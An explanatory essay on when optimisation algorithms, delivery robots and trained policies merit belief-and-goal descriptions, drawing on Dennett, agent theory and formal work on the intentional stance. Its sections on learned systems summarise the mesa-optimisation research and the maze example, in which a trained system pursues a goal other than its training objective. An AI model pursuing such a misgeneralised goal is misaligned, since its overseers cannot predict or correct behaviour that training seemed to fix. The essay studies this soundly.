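# Describing optimisation algorithms in terms of beliefs and goals, and whether single-objective systems need such explanations

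## What a belief-and-goal explanation claims

A belief-and-goal explanation accounts for what a system does by naming an outcome it pursues, the information it has about how to get there, and a rule for choosing what serves the outcome given that information. People explain one another this way all the time, as in "she took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and thought it would rain." Engineers and users explain programs this way too, saying that a route planner "wants" the quickest road and "thinks" the bridge is closed. For a program, a mechanical description is always available as an alternative. It gives the behaviour as a rule from inputs and internal state to outputs, without mentioning goals or beliefs. The program's code, together with any numbers it has learned, is one such description.

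Optimisation algorithms search for the option that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. They are useful for comparing belief-goal descriptions with mechanical ones because each algorithm comes with something like a goal already written down, and many keep estimates that look like beliefs. A reader who has the code can also compare the two descriptions line by line, which nobody can yet do for a person.

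### Three ways to predict a chess move

The standard example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), is a person trying to predict the next move of a chess computer they are playing against. Suppose the computer has several dozen legal moves, and all but one would lose the game immediately.

Dennett describes three stances for predicting a chess computer's next move, all of which lead to the same prediction. A predictor who takes the physical stance uses the machine's physical make-up and the laws of physics to trace the currents from the last key press through every circuit until a move appears. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be an enormous and pointless labour. A predictor who takes the design stance assumes that the machine works as designed and follows its program's instructions on paper. She can do this at a fine grain, with transistors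 as the smallest parts, or at a coarse one, with one part that proposes strategies and another that tests their consequences. A predictor who takes the intentional stance needs to know neither the circuits nor the code. She treats the computer as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. She reasons that it knows the rules and the position and wants to win, so it will play the one move that does not lose.

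The three stances fail in different ways. Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, such as one caused by flood water in the machine's cabinet. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and it also fails if the machine works perfectly but overlooks the saving move because its programmers did a poor job. But the intentional stance requires far less information. Dennett held that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had little choice but to use the intentional stance. He saw no inconsistency in the same person taking the intentional stance when playing the machine, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

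In most positions the prediction is less precise. The opponent lists the legal moves and ranks them, and Dennett estimates in *Kinds of Minds* that this usually rules out all but four or five. The method also depends on the predictor's own skill, as Dennett conceded in 1971. Current programs play far better than any human, so a human opponent can predict with confidence that the program will win, but can predict relatively few of its moves.

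### Belief, goal and objective

To make an intentional prediction, according to Dennett, one must specify the system's goals, its constraints (in chess, the rules and the starting position) and its information, including misinformation. A chess computer's information may concern its opponent as well as the board, so a player might predict one move if the computer has data on his fondness for exchanging knights for bishops, and another if it has none. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), surveying agent theories in *Agents as Intentional Systems*, similarly divide mental terms into information attitudes, such as belief, and "pro-attitudes", which guide action. They suggest that any account of an agent must contain at least one of each.

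A belief, in the sense used here, is information that a system has and that affects what it does. Dennett gives the example of a man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read. The man has the information in a way, but he cannot act on it. Similarly, a number stored in a program's memory is not one of the program's beliefs if no later step reads it. A system can have beliefs in this sense without consciousness or language. Dennett says that one may speak of "belief-analogues" or an information store instead without changing the predictions.

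A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that makes the behaviour a sensible choice given the beliefs. Beliefs and goals have to be attributed together, because a man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he also wants to stay dry.

An objective is more definite than a goal. It is the quantity that engineers wrote or trained an algorithm to make large or small, and it may or may not also be the system's goal. For example, engineers might train a chess program to guess the moves that masters made in a large file of old games. The objective is the share of wrong guesses, which training reduces. An opponent playing against the finished program will probably do best to treat it as aiming at checkmate, because the masters were, even though nothing the program does in the game reduces the share of wrong guesses.

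A single-objective system has one fixed objective that governs its behaviour throughout the period being described. A chess program that adds up points for captured pieces, king safety and control of the centre is a single-objective system if the weights stay fixed, because it combines these considerations into one score. If an operator switches the program from playing for a win to playing for a draw halfway through a game, it has a single objective in each half but not over the whole game.

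### A robot at a fork

An invented example shows how these pieces fit together and introduces the few technical terms the algorithms need. A delivery robot reaches a fork. The left corridor takes 2 minutes when it is clear and 12 when a trolley blocks it, which happens one time in five. The right corridor always takes 6 minutes. A sensor at the fork reports whether the left corridor is blocked or clear, and it is right four times in five in either case. The objective is to minimise the average delivery time.

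The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Without a sensor reading, the expected time on the left is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 minutes, which beats 6. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e* arrives:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

If the sensor reads "blocked", the probability of a blockage rises from 0.2 to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. The expected time on the left is then 7 minutes, so the right corridor is better. If the sensor reads "clear", the probability falls to about 0.06 and the left corridor is still better.

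The robot senses its surroundings, acts to change them, and senses them again, in a cycle that textbooks call the agent-environment loop. Payne (2013), in *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as a computer system that sits in such an environment and acts autonomously to meet its "delegated objectives", a phrase that implies the objective originates outside the machine. The trolley is part of the hidden state of the world, which the robot's sensors do not settle, whereas in chess both players can see the whole board. A decision problem in which the system has to estimate a hidden state from observations is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. ("Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next.) The robot's belief state is its probability distribution over the hidden facts, which changes as observations arrive.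 After the worrying reading, it assigns 0.5 to "blocked" and 0.5 to "clear". A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each history or state.

The robot's policy is to turn right if the sensor reads "blocked" and left otherwise, which is a complete mechanical description of what it does at the fork. The belief-goal description, which includes a probability of a blockage and a preference for short trips, predicts the same turns. Someone watching the robot therefore cannot tell whether it calculates probabilities at each visit or looks up the rule. Dennett makes the general point that predicting a system's behaviour from beliefs and goals attributed to it does not assume any particular design, so a successful prediction cannot confirm one.

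The two possibilities lead to different behaviour when something changes. Suppose the right corridor now takes 8 minutes and the robot's map includes the new figure. When the sensor reads "blocked", a robot that does the sum will go left, since 7 is less than 8, while a robot that has only the one-line rule will still turn right.

Real algorithms differ in how much of this structure they contain. Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting of something expensive to test, such as a drug recipe, by keeping a probability model of the results and using it to choose the next trial. Dynamic programming solves a problem of many steps by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route through a network by always extending the partial route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining.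 Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Gradient descent reduces a quantity by repeatedly adjusting a set of numbers in the direction in which the quantity falls fastest. It is easy to identify an objective in all five and a belief in Bayesian optimisation, but a belief is much harder to identify in gradient descent.

### Possible and necessary

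One can describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, believing that the ground lies straight below, and preferring the shortest way there. This description correctly predicts that the stone will drop when someone lets go of it, but it seems unnecessary. When Dennett discusses a falling stone, he uses only the physical stance, attributing weight to the stone and applying the law of gravity. The law also predicts more, such as a time of about two seconds for a drop of 20 metres, while the belief-goal description gives no time at all. Nor does that description predict that a stone landing on a ledge will stay there when the ground is a few centimetres to one side. A defender could reply that the stone believes the ledge is the ground. Repairs like this are always available, and there is even a proof that some belief-goal description exists for any behaviour.

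Two more examples show that a description in terms of beliefs and desires can be possible but useless, either because it predicts nothing new or because a simpler account is available. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers the lectern in front of him, which one could credit with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there. The resulting prediction that the lectern will stay put is correct, but everyone already knew that it would, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, quoted by Wooldridge and Jennings, calls it perfectly coherent to treat a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current when it believes that someone wants it to. This description correctly predicts when the light will go on and off, but Shoham objects that it "does not buy us anything", because people understand the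 mechanism well enough to have a simpler account.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1978 that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve it, but is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. Strict necessity is therefore the wrong test. A system needs a belief-goal description for a given purpose when, without it, someone with that purpose would lose predictions or explanations that no simpler account supplies. On this reading, the answer can vary with the purpose. Dennett, for example, calls belief talk about an alarm clock unnecessary for understanding why it rings, but notes that one might use such talk to teach a child to use the clock.

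Wooldridge and Jennings define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. They grant that knowing more about a system usually lessens the need for this stance, but argue that even full technical knowledge may not remove it. As an example, they point out that nobody would cite a computer's complete specification to explain why a menu opens when a user clicks on an icon. This shows only that people need a description that leaves out detail. "Clicking on this icon opens that menu" leaves out nearly all the detail and is still mechanical. A belief-goal description of an algorithm therefore has to be better than the best short mechanical description, not just better than the full code listing.

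Even if the need for talk of belief depends on the observer's purposes and knowledge, Dennett argues that its success does not. Anyone is free to adopt or decline the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. But they would miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements, even those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Those movements are all ways of ordering the shares, and one finds that pattern by asking what people believe and want. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) observes that the idea of an optional stance has drawn criticism, often intemperate.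 The claim about predictive success is easier to defend, at least for algorithms, because whether observers call the delivery robot a believer makes no difference to which way it turns after the map changes.

A belief-goal description assumes that a system chooses sensibly, so it cannot explain how the system manages to. Dennett compares this to a loan. A theorist who speaks of signals, messages or commands inside a system borrows intelligence, and must repay it by finding a mechanism that does the work with no intelligent reader inside. For an algorithm, the programmer has already supplied that mechanism in the code. The case for keeping the belief-goal description must then rest on what it predicts, or on how briefly it states those predictions.

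The first step in judging a particular algorithm is to settle which system is meant, since the robot at the fork, the software that computed its one-line rule and the firm that set the delivery target may have different goals, or none. The second is to look for something that could serve as a belief and something that could serve as a goal. The judge then varies each separately, as with the lengthened corridor, and checks whether behaviour changes as the belief-goal description predicts. If it does, the judge compares that description with the best mechanical one on what each predicts and how much each assumes. The question of whether anyone needs the belief-goal description should wait until after this comparison. A sceptic has the strongest case with single-objective systems, because a goal that never changes is easy to absorb into a fixed rule, as the robot's preference for short trips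 is absorbed into "turn right if the sensor reads 'blocked'".

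## Deciding which system is being described

Whether an algorithm is an agent depends on which system "algorithm" refers to. The word can mean a procedure a programmer has written, one run of that procedure on a computer, the product of the run, or a machine that acts on the product. A belief or goal that fits one of these often does not fit another. The table identifies these systems for two delivery robots, one that plans its route with a search program and one that steers by a policy from a training program.

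| Candidate | Robot that plans its route | Robot with a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | The code of the search program | The code of the training program |
| Run | One search, on one map, between two points | One training session, lasting perhaps a week |
| Product | A list of corridors | The policy, stored as a file of numbers |
| Acting machine | The robot that follows the list | The robot that runs the policy |

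### A robot that plans its route

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a hospital's storeroom to a ward. Its map shows a 90-metre route through the courtyard and a 110-metre route past the canteen. The robot's written procedure for finding the shortest route between two points works on any map. It contains nothing about this hospital, so nothing in it could serve as a belief about the courtyard. A run of the procedure is a better candidate for having beliefs and goals, because it takes the map as input, records the partial routes it has examined, and picks the courtyard route by comparing total lengths on the map. The route itself is only a list of corridors, with no criterion and no way to take in information.

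Now suppose someone locks the courtyard door without updating the map. Another run of the search will correctly return the same route, because that is still the shortest route on the map. The robot drives to the door and has to stop. If it then marks the door as closed and starts a new run, it will turn round and go past the canteen. In a belief-goal description, the robot believed that the door was open and then changed its mind. That description fits neither run of the search, because each uses a single map from start to finish. The robot's goal can also differ from the search's. A robot low on charge may drive to its charger first, although the search takes no account of batteries.

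*Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) similarly distinguishes a program that solves a mathematical optimisation problem from a system that, like a human, pushes its environment in a certain direction. The run is an optimiser in the first sense, and the robot is one in the second, but only because someone has connected the search to its wheels.

The same procedure can work on a model of things or on the things themselves, so reading the code more closely would not settle the matter. Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, imagines someone searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. She can put each rock on a balance against the reference weight, throw it away if it is heavier, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. Or she can weigh every rock beforehand, type the masses into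 a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons on the numbers. Only the spreadsheet contains anything like beliefs about mass, because the balance method compares rocks without measuring the mass of any of them. The spreadsheet's entries can be wrong if the scale has drifted, and they could be used equally well to find the lightest rock.

### A robot with a trained policy

Engineers train a second robot in a simulator, where it earns a point for each delivery and loses a little for each second it takes. The training program adjusts the numbers that make up the policy so that the average score rises. After a week the engineers copy the numbers to the real robot and switch the training program off.

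This product, a policy, does more than a list of corridors because it gives different actions for different sensor readings. But the policy file does nothing until a machine runs it, so a question about what the policy wants is really about the robot that runs it.

Changing the score shows which system it governs. If the engineers start to reward slow, quiet driving halfway through the week, the training run will start moving the numbers towards slower policies. If they make the same change a day after copying the numbers to the robot, the robot will drive exactly as before. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the general point that a learned system's behaviour no longer depends on the training objective once training has finished. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what someone or something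 optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, and they allow that many systems have a purpose but no goal.

The separation is less clean if the robot keeps learning while it works. The acting machine then contains a training run, so a change to the score will eventually change how it drives. Demski (2019) notes in *Selection vs Control* that researchers developed reinforcement learning with this sort of continual learner in mind, but very often use it to produce an effective agent rather than as the agent itself. The phrase "reinforcement learning agent" can therefore mean either the learner or the trained system it produces.

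### Serving an end and pursuing it

On some definitions, a system optimises for a goal whenever the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled. Daniel Filan objected in 2018 that a bottle cap passes this test because it keeps water in the bottle, though hardly anyone would say it is trying to. So does a worker's liver, with a high bank balance as the goal, because the worker could not earn without it. Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the test also misses real optimisers. Suppose a delivery robot chooses short routes, but a standby robot would take over immediately if the first disappeared and would deliver just as fast. Deliveries would be no worse without the first robot, so it fails the test.

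Hubinger and colleagues deal with the bottle cap by defining optimisers by what happens inside them. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The cap is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The purpose of an image-labelling network is to make few errors, but in general it does not search either. Training could, however, produce a network with its own planning procedure. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the objective used in its search the mesa-objective. On this definition, the search run in the hospital is an optimiser, but the list of corridors is not. Whether the trained robot is one depends on what its numbers compute, which nobody can determine by watching it drive. Hubinger and colleagues consider search enough structure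 to expect a coherent goal, but they concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

Demski objects that the definition covers what he calls selection but leaves out control. His example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly constructs a candidate and gets a score for it. It can try any candidate, and only the last choice matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only once. It cannot try several paths and keep the best, and each turn affects which later turns are possible. Such a missile might have a simple model of where its target is and steer by a formula, without any search (Demski is not sure how real ones work). It would then have something close to a belief but, under the internal-search definition, no goal. That seems the wrong result for anyone who wants to predict where the missile will go.

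Many systems involve both selection and control. A chess program controls a single real game, in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by selection among imagined ones. Demski also considers a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds. The problem looks like selection because earlier pulls do not change the odds, but he counts it as control because the gambler keeps the winnings or losses from every pull. By the same reasoning, a gambler with free practice pulls could follow the same rule and be doing selection. Demski ends by suggesting that the distinction may be between kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object, and says that he is still somewhat confused about it. A distinction between kinds of analysis is enough for the hospital robot, because one can analyse the run as selection on the map and the robot as control in the building.

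Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, draws a wider boundary that includes both the optimiser and whatever it works on. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller target set, and still gets there after a disturbance. A ball in a valley and a growing tree both qualify, though nobody can say which part of the tree does the optimising. A capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because it merely stays as it was, and a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to return.

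Flint's computing example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)². The slope at *x* is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the current estimate. From a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates keep rising towards 1.41421. If someone changes the estimate to 3 mid-run, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still arrives at 1.41421. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.41421 instead, and an estimate of 100 makes the steps grow without limit, so Flint's claim that the program recovers from any number is too strong. Within a limited range, though, it corrects disturbances that would break most software.

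Flint's test needs no access to the code, and he adds a measure relevant to goals. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to another room, but no such change will make a ball roll to another spot. A reviewer commenting below Flint's essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent, unlike a ball, can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This is a serious gap for belief-goal descriptions, because a system can return to its target without having any information about where it is.

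### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that choosing the system does not settle whether it is an agent. They take agency to be the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and divide it into four properties. An observer must make a choice before judging each property, and these choices together form what they call a reference frame.

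An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and someone has to draw it. The boundary around a person wielding a stick may or may not include the stick. The boundary around a learning program built on a neural network may include the random-number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change which policy counts as optimal. An agent must also be the source of its actions, like a bird flapping its wings and unlike a wall struck by a wrecking ball. Whether a system meets this condition depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.

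The remaining properties are a goal and adaptivity. An observer could say that even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C, so the observer needs some principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. Whether a fixed policy is adaptive depends on whether any change of action in response to input counts as adapting, or only a change in the rule.

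The comparison with physics suggests relativity in a strict sense. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and both statements are exact. Vagueness is different because nobody can say at exactly what height a person becomes tall. Abel and colleagues seem to mix relativity and vagueness with simpler things. Two boundaries pick out two systems, and each may have its own definite answer, though they foresee this objection and reply that their case does not rest on boundaries alone. "Adaptive" has two meanings in the example, and the disagreement disappears once the speakers choose one. Whether a goal is meaningful looks like a vague question, at least if we judge it by how useful it is to mention the goal, because usefulness comes in degrees. The choice of causal variables comes closest to relativity, but a modeller who leaves the map out of a model of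 the hospital robot has still missed something that affects its turns.

Abel and colleagues' premises also don't fully support their conclusion. On the source of action, they claim only that there are cases in which two plausible frames disagree, but their conclusion covers any measurement of any system's agency. They also say the choice of frame is arbitrary, which isn't clear, since they themselves suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing one. They acknowledge that they give neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They do establish that "is it an agent?" is an incomplete question, but it does not follow that a completed version has no right answer.

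### Mistaking one system for another

Someone who says that the search program wants to deliver the parcel has given the run a goal that belongs, at most, to the robot. The run would go through the same steps if the hospital on the map had never been built. When the robot arrives late because of the locked door, an engineer who thinks of search and robot as one system may rewrite the search, which worked perfectly, instead of correcting the map. Demski describes mixing up selection and control as confusing the map with the territory, because a search can do only as well as its model allows, while the robot's success depends on the actual world.

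The corresponding mistake with the second robot is to attribute the training procedure's goal to the trained policy. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. During training every door is red, and the system earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Engineers then put the finished system into mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to the blue doors, or it may go just as reliably to the red objects. The engineers cannot tell from the reward function which policy they have, because both earn the full reward in every training maze, so they have to test the finished system. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to people deciding not to have children, although evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing.

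## What keeps the description from being empty

Once it is clear which system someone is describing, finding a belief and a goal for it is easy, because every system has some belief-goal description. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) established this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, an overview whose proofs appear in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Since such a description is available for any system, it gives no reason to treat a particular system as having beliefs and goals, and anyone judging whether it has them needs further conditions.

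### A belief and a goal for every system

The framework covers only what a system does and ignores what is inside it. At each step, the system produces one of a finite set of actions, possibly at random, and receives one of a finite set of sensor values. McGregor and colleagues model such a system as a transducer, an object that gives a probability for each possible output and, after producing an output and receiving an input, becomes another transducer that governs the next step. A policy is a transducer from sensor values to actions. They assume an observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise.

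A teleo-environment is a transducer that takes in actions and gives out sensor values. At each step it also produces a success or no-success signal that the system cannot see. The system's supposed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. Its supposed belief is that the world works as the teleo-environment does, though the real world may be quite different. If the system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, meaning that no other policy has a higher probability of success in it, the observer may attribute that belief and goal to the system.

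An observer can attribute some belief and goal to every system. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, success never occurs, so every policy has a success probability of zero and every policy is optimal. The observer can therefore describe any system as wanting something it believes it can never get. Because this description fits any behaviour, it can't be used to predict what the system will do.

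A natural response is to require a teleo-environment for which the policy is the only optimal one, so that anyone who knows the belief and the goal can work out the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a teleo-environment exists exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same action after the same history.

One half of the proof shows that a policy that randomises cannot be the only best policy. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, just as tossing a coin between A and B mixes "always A" with "always B". Its success probability is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. The other half takes a given deterministic policy and constructs an environment in which it is the only best policy. Success has a 3/4 chance of occurring at each step until the system departs from the policy, and the doom environment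 takes over from the next step. A system that always follows the policy succeeds with probability 1. Any other system has some chance of departing from it before succeeding, and therefore some chance of never succeeding.

Consider a device that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, whatever its input. On the description that this construction supplies, it wants a success and believes that any output that breaks the alternation will ruin its chances for good. A device that started 0, 1, 1 would get three chances before its luck ran out, and would fail with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Alternating for ever is the only way to bring that risk down to zero, so the belief and the goal together predict every output. But whoever wrote the description had to copy the sequence into the belief first. (The figure of 3/4 is arbitrary, but it has to be less than 1. If success were certain at some step, nothing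 the device did later would matter, and other sequences would be just as good.)

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because agents cannot be recognised just by whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal under some belief. The theorem covers most software, since even a program that uses random numbers is deterministic if its random-number generator starts from a fixed seed. One remedy is to ask which description of the behaviour is shorter. Another is to limit the beliefs and goals that an observer may attribute.

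### Beliefs that have to follow a rule

Someone who attributes beliefs to a falling stone could revise the attributed belief after the stone landed on a ledge, because the original description didn't specify when the belief would change or to what. An observer who has to state an updating rule in advance can't do this.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) set out a requirement of this kind in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. Their aim, as *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes it, was to find what properties a physical system must have before anyone can claim that it has a Bayesian prior over a hidden variable. Here the observer does look inside. A machine has internal states, and its inputs move it from one to another. An interpretation assigns to each internal state *m* a belief, ψₘ, which is a probability distribution over a hidden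 variable, and adds a model of how that variable produces the inputs. It is consistent if the machine's changes of state always agree with Bayes' rule. For a hidden variable that stays the same, an input *i* that moves the machine from *m* to *m*′ must satisfy

ψₘ′(*h*) = P(*i* | *h*) × ψₘ(*h*) / P(*i*)

where P(*i*) is the probability of the input according to the belief at *m*.

Suppose the delivery robot has to wait at the fork until a light signals it to go. It takes a reading every second, and each reading has an independent 80% chance of being correct. The robot stores only an integer *n*, which starts at 0, rises by 1 after each "blocked" reading and falls by 1 after each "clear" reading. The odds of a blockage start at 1 to 4, and by Bayes' rule each "blocked" multiplies them by 4 and each "clear" divides them by 4. An observer can therefore interpret *n* as the belief that the corridor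 is blocked with probability 4ⁿ/(4ⁿ + 4), which is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after one "blocked" and 0.8 after two. An observer who instead assigned 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 under the same model would violate Bayes' rule.

The counter therefore has a consistent interpretation, though nothing in it looks like a probability. It also has many others. For example, if the sensor is right nine times in ten in the observer's model, each reading changes the odds by a factor of 9, and a different set of beliefs is consistent. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine may have several non-equivalent interpretations, and that nobody can choose between them from its internal dynamics alone. There is always a useless interpretation, in which the machine has a fixed belief about something that never affects its inputs.

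So far the observer has interpreted the machine only as drawing conclusions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and a goal. The observer supplies a decision problem, with hidden states, the effects of actions and a reward, and assigns a belief about the hidden states to each of the machine's internal states. These beliefs must update by Bayes' rule, allowing for the effects of the machine's own actions, and the machine's output in each internal state must be the optimal action for the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for a machine together with such a problem.

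If *p* is the probability of a blockage, the left corridor takes the robot at the fork 2 + 10*p* minutes on average, so the 6-minute right corridor is better when *p* is above 0.4. A robot that turns right whenever *n* is at least 1 meets both conditions, but given the same beliefs and goal, one that turns right only when *n* is at least 2 does not.

Biehl and Virgo's own example is less transparent. The machine's state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, and it outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. When *m* is small and the input is 1, the new state is 15/(6*m* + 20) − 1/2, so a machine at 0 moves to 0.25. Reading *m* as the probability that a hidden variable equals 1, in a control problem that E. J. Sondik published in 1978, explains this otherwise arbitrary-looking formula. If *m* is 0, the variable is certainly 2 now and is equally likely to be 1 or 2 at the next step. Input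 1 then has probability 1/5 if the variable is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2, so Bayes' rule gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. Sondik had already worked out the optimal policy, which switches at 0.1188.

These beliefs must be consistent, but they can be wrong. If builders brick up the left corridor, a robot whose model doesn't allow for walls will reason soundly to wrong conclusions. The conditions also allow a machine to do anything after an input that its supposed model treats as impossible. However, Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating. If the robot's counter cannot go above 3, another "blocked" input at that point leaves the odds at 16 to 1 when they should rise to 64 to 1. The interpretation then fails, even though the robot would almost always turn the same way as before. Real software rounds its numbers, so a judge will usually have to accept approximate agreement.

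Returning to descriptions from the outside, McGregor and colleagues found that the updating rule needs an unexpected extra condition. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after one step is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The observer has to update on the action, on the sensor value and on success not having occurred at that step. The system never sees the success signal, and success may in fact have occurred. They call this value-laden filtering. ("Filtering" is the statistical term for updating beliefs about something that changes while data arrive.)

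In one example, a system's goal is to succeed at least once, and it cannot tell two environments, X and Y, apart. With probability 0.9 it succeeds at the first step and enters X. Otherwise it fails and enters Y. Action A then brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. Further successes count for nothing, so the choice of action matters only in Y. Choosing A leaves the overall probability of at least one success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. The optimal system therefore acts as if it were certainly in Y, even though ordinary updating assigns probability 0.9 to X.

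An observer who finds that belief odd can change the goal instead. McGregor and colleagues show how to alter any teleo-environment so that success can occur only once, without changing any policy's chance of success. The system then believes, by ordinary updating, that it is probably in X, and chooses B because there is nothing left to gain in X. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour and differ only in how they divide the explanation between belief and goal.

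Requiring consistency over time does not rule out the alternating device. After it outputs 0, its updated belief is that any next output except 1 will ruin its chances of reaching its goal, which again matches what it does. If nothing limits the policies a system could have had, every belief and goal an observer may attribute to it passes this test.

### When memory is limited

The guarantee can fail for a system that is only the best in a limited class. McGregor and colleagues adapt the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second. The driver has no memory, so cannot tell whether any exits have already passed. The only available policies are to continue past each exit with some fixed probability *p* and otherwise leave.

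The driver succeeds by continuing once and then leaving, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). A driver who always continues or always leaves never succeeds. Success is most likely at *p* = 1/2, where the driver succeeds one time in four. The uniquely optimal policy in this class is therefore random, whereas among unrestricted policies only a deterministic one can be uniquely optimal.

Suppose the driver has passed the first exit. The updated problem is to take the next one, so the best policy is to leave with a probability as close to 1 as possible. The driver still leaves only half the time, because a policy without memory cannot change. Once the observer updates the belief and goal that explained the driver's behaviour at the first exit, they no longer explain it at the second.

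The same problem can occur without randomness. McGregor and colleagues describe a deterministic machine that must make a special opening move and then copy whatever input it last received. It has exactly as many memory states as there are inputs to copy, so the opening move has to share a state with one of them, and the machine can never copy perfectly. It is the best machine of its size for the whole task, but after the opening move, another machine of the same size would copy better.

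Value-laden filtering provably works if the class of policies is closed under splicing, meaning that for any two policies in the class, the class also contains one that follows the first until a particular history has occurred and then acts as the second would after that history. A memory limit tends to break this condition, because a system needs memory to recognise that the history has occurred. Every real program has limited memory, so the fact that a program's supposed beliefs do not update perfectly is not enough to show that it has none.

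### Changing the belief and the goal separately

McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework omits Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework determines which beliefs and goals an observer may attribute, but not which are natural or useful, and they suspect that a better account of limited reasoning would help. They also leave out the form a belief takes. Someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that the number squared is 49, although both statements describe the same jar. Such differences seem to matter for explaining a system's delays and mistakes.

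Another limitation is that a teleo-environment contains the belief and the goal in one object, and McGregor and colleagues say the two are hard to separate. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai asks why human preferences should separate into beliefs and values at all. Dai cites Vladimir Nesov's observation that if a probability function and a utility function (a score for each outcome) can represent a set of preferences, two probability functions can too. One can then mix these two until it is unclear which represents beliefs and which represents values.

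A related trade-off appears at the fork. After one "blocked", the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to a blockage. Going left instead of right loses 6 minutes if the corridor is blocked and saves 4 if it is clear. The expected loss of 0.5 × 6 = 3 minutes is greater than the expected saving of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the robot goes right. Another robot might assign only 0.2 to a blockage but count each minute lost to a blockage as 2.5 minutes and each minute saved in a clear corridor as 0.625. It would get the same totals, 3 and 2, and also go right.

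Dai tentatively suggests that separate probability and utility functions are more convenient to compute with, because new evidence changes only the probability function. People with similar starting beliefs but different values can also share conclusions without passing on all their evidence. A disagreement among the commenters shows how the distinction between beliefs and values can become unclear. If someone pokes a barking dog with a hot poker, the dog may bark less afterwards. One commenter says that the dog still wants to avoid pain and has learned that barking leads to it. Another suggests that the connections that trigger barking have simply weakened, in which case it is unclear whether a belief or a value has changed.

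*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* looks for the separation inside the system. Roughly, a system is mechanistically goal-directed if someone can divide it into a fairly compact part that holds the goal and an optimisation process that can achieve that goal in a broad range of environments. The essay also cites a warning that talk of goals becomes empty if the range of possible goals is too wide, as happened with the alternating device.

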